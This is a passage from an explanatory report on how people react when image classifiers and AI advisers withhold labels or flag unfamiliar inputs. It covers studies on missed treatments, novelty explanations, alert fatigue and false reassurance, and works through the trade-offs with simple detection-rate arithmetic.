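| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. The extra missed treatments remained even though everyone in the group had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

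The extra misses came mainly from clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool. Their miss rate rose by 13 points, compared with 2 points for those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not statistically test the difference between the two increases, so the result only weakly suggests that training would help.

The model had been trained on all of these conditions, but a skin app that withholds its label could cause the same misunderstanding. Some users who normally see "melanoma" or "mole" may take a missing label to mean there is nothing to worry about. "The system could not assess this picture" would be safer than "No result", and the app should also explain what to do next, such as taking another photograph or seeing a doctor.

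### Showing similar pictures or new content

Showing users the training pictures most similar to an input helps them judge whether the input is unfamiliar. If the closest training pictures to a portrait are all close-ups of moles, users can see the mismatch without a score. This method works least well for unknown classes that resemble known ones, because similar pictures can make a wrong label look right, as they seem to have done in the earlier ImageNet test.

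Stoica and colleagues built a detector whose scoring also produces explanations. For each class other than the predicted one, it finds nearby features that would make the network choose that class instead. It then averages the distances to these alternatives, because unfamiliar inputs tend to lie close to the boundaries between classes. The alternatives can show a user how easily the label could have been different. But if the input is a fox and the network has no fox class, the user would learn that "dog" could easily have been "cat", when both labels are wrong.

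One can also show users which parts of a picture are new. In *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, Lee and Wagstaff (2019) describe a method that builds a model of the pictures selected so far. For another picture with features $x$, the model makes the closest reconstruction $\hat{x}$ it can from what it has already seen, and the difference

$$r = x - \hat{x}$$

is the new content. The larger the difference, the more novel the picture. A second network turns both $\hat{x}$ and $r$ back into pictures for the user. In one example, the known content of a yellow daisy looked like a pile of lemons, while the new content emphasised the flower's dark centre and the texture of its petals.

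Lee and Wagstaff tested these explanations with 20 pictures of mostly yellow things, such as lemons, corn and school buses. People answered whether each picture showed a type of object absent from the earlier pictures, a new aspect of a familiar type, only unimportant new details, or a duplicate. They could also say they were not sure. Of the 280 people who finished, 121 saw the explanations and 159 did not.

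Overall, the explanations had no significant effect on how often people reported a new type of object. They did change the answers for six pictures:

- People with explanations were *more* likely to report a new type for corn next to a green can, a daisy with a yellow centre, and a picture of very green bananas. All three classes had already appeared.
- They were *less* likely to report a new type for the second, third and fifth pictures, each of which showed a class they had not seen before.

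Lee and Wagstaff count the first three as successes because the pictures did contain new details. But people could have chosen "new aspect" for those pictures. If the aim is to recognise new classes, all six changes were for the worse. Lee and Wagstaff suggest that people did not yet understand the explanations when the early pictures appeared. This is plausible, and would be a reason to give users practice first.

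Answering with explanations also seems to have taken more effort. Only 61% of the people who received them finished the survey, compared with 80% of the others, and "not sure" answers were about four times as common, though still rare. Because of the uneven dropout, the two groups were no longer fully comparable by the end, and those who finished with explanations tended to have more education.

### False alarms that teach users to ignore warnings

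In the earlier example with 2% unknowns, only about one warning in five was correct. A user who checks the flagged pictures will notice this and may start to dismiss the warnings without looking. If the detector catches 60% of unknown pictures but the user acts on only half of the warnings, the warnings lead the user to reject just 30% of the unknown pictures.

Evidence that users tire of frequent warnings comes mainly from medicine. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) cite research by Ancker and colleagues in which large numbers of recommendations from clinical software caused "alert fatigue" and made clinicians accept far fewer of them. They also describe a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI recommendations because evaluating them took too much effort. None of the experiments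 on withheld or flagged labels lasted long enough to measure fatigue properly. For example, Park and colleagues' participants spent about 15 minutes on the task, and half of their inputs were unsuitable.

False alarms may also mostly affect certain users. Park and colleagues point out that a skin classifier trained only on pale skin could reject pictures of darker skin as unfamiliar. The overall false alarm rate could then be 5% while the rate for some people is much higher. Those people would either learn to ignore the warnings or get no useful answer from the app. Developers should therefore measure false alarms separately for different groups of users and cameras.

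A more lenient threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unknowns. Another option is to reduce the work each alarm causes. *DEEPLENS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that groups unfamiliar texts by topic and highlights their important words. In a test with 24 programmers, people found an average of 3.54 kinds of unfamiliar text with these features and 1.25 without them. The same idea could work for pictures. A developer who sees 50 flagged foxes in one group can deal with them together and perhaps add a fox class, without users being interrupted by 50 separate warnings. Grouping does not help someone who has to decide about a single picture immediately.

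### Missed unknowns that look safe

If a system sometimes warns its users, they may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the label is reliable. When the detector fails to flag a fox, the user sees "dog" just as they would for a real dog. If the system also showed a familiarity score like the one in the health study, the user would see a score above 90 for the fox.

Wolczynski and colleagues found that withholding some advice can change how people treat later advice. In their experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser showed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions, after instructions that it would give recommendations when it judged them useful. The researchers then measured how often people changed their answer to match the adviser's on the last two decisions:

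| | Adviser always gave advice | Adviser sometimes withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between the two groups, although the fall in the second row could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the rise among self-rated experts mostly to having less advice to consider. All the advice in this experiment was good, so accepting more of it did no harm. But if experts became equally willing to accept a classifier's unflagged labels, they would also accept more of the wrong labels it gives to unknown inputs that the detector missed.

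A rough calculation shows how much extra trust a warning system can afford. Suppose that users accept a share $a$ of wrong labels when there are no warnings. With warnings, suppose they reject every flagged label but accept a share $b$ of the wrong labels that the detector misses. If the detection rate is $d$, the warnings reduce the number of accepted unknowns only when

$$(1 - d)\,b < a$$

In the earlier ImageNet test without explanations, users accepted 29% of wrong labels. If warnings flagged 60% of unknowns, they would help unless users accepted the labels on more than 72% of the missed unknowns. But softmax confidence on a ResNet-50 detected only about 14% of the very near unknowns from ImageNet. At that rate, the benefit would disappear if users accepted the labels on 34% of the missed unknowns, up from 29%.

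Near unknowns also get the most plausible labels. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, interviewed people with a machine-learning background about object recognition systems. The interviewees judged plausible mistakes less severe than implausible ones. A user is likely to notice the mistake when a portrait is labelled "vascular lesion", even without a warning. A fox labelled "dog" is easier to overlook, and the detector is also more likely to miss it.

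Developers can tell users that the detector misses some unknown classes, and can keep a "none of these" button next to every label, with or without a warning. To test whether the warnings create false reassurance, they can show two groups of users the same unknown-class inputs that the detector missed, with the warning system on for only one group, and compare how many wrong labels each group accepts.
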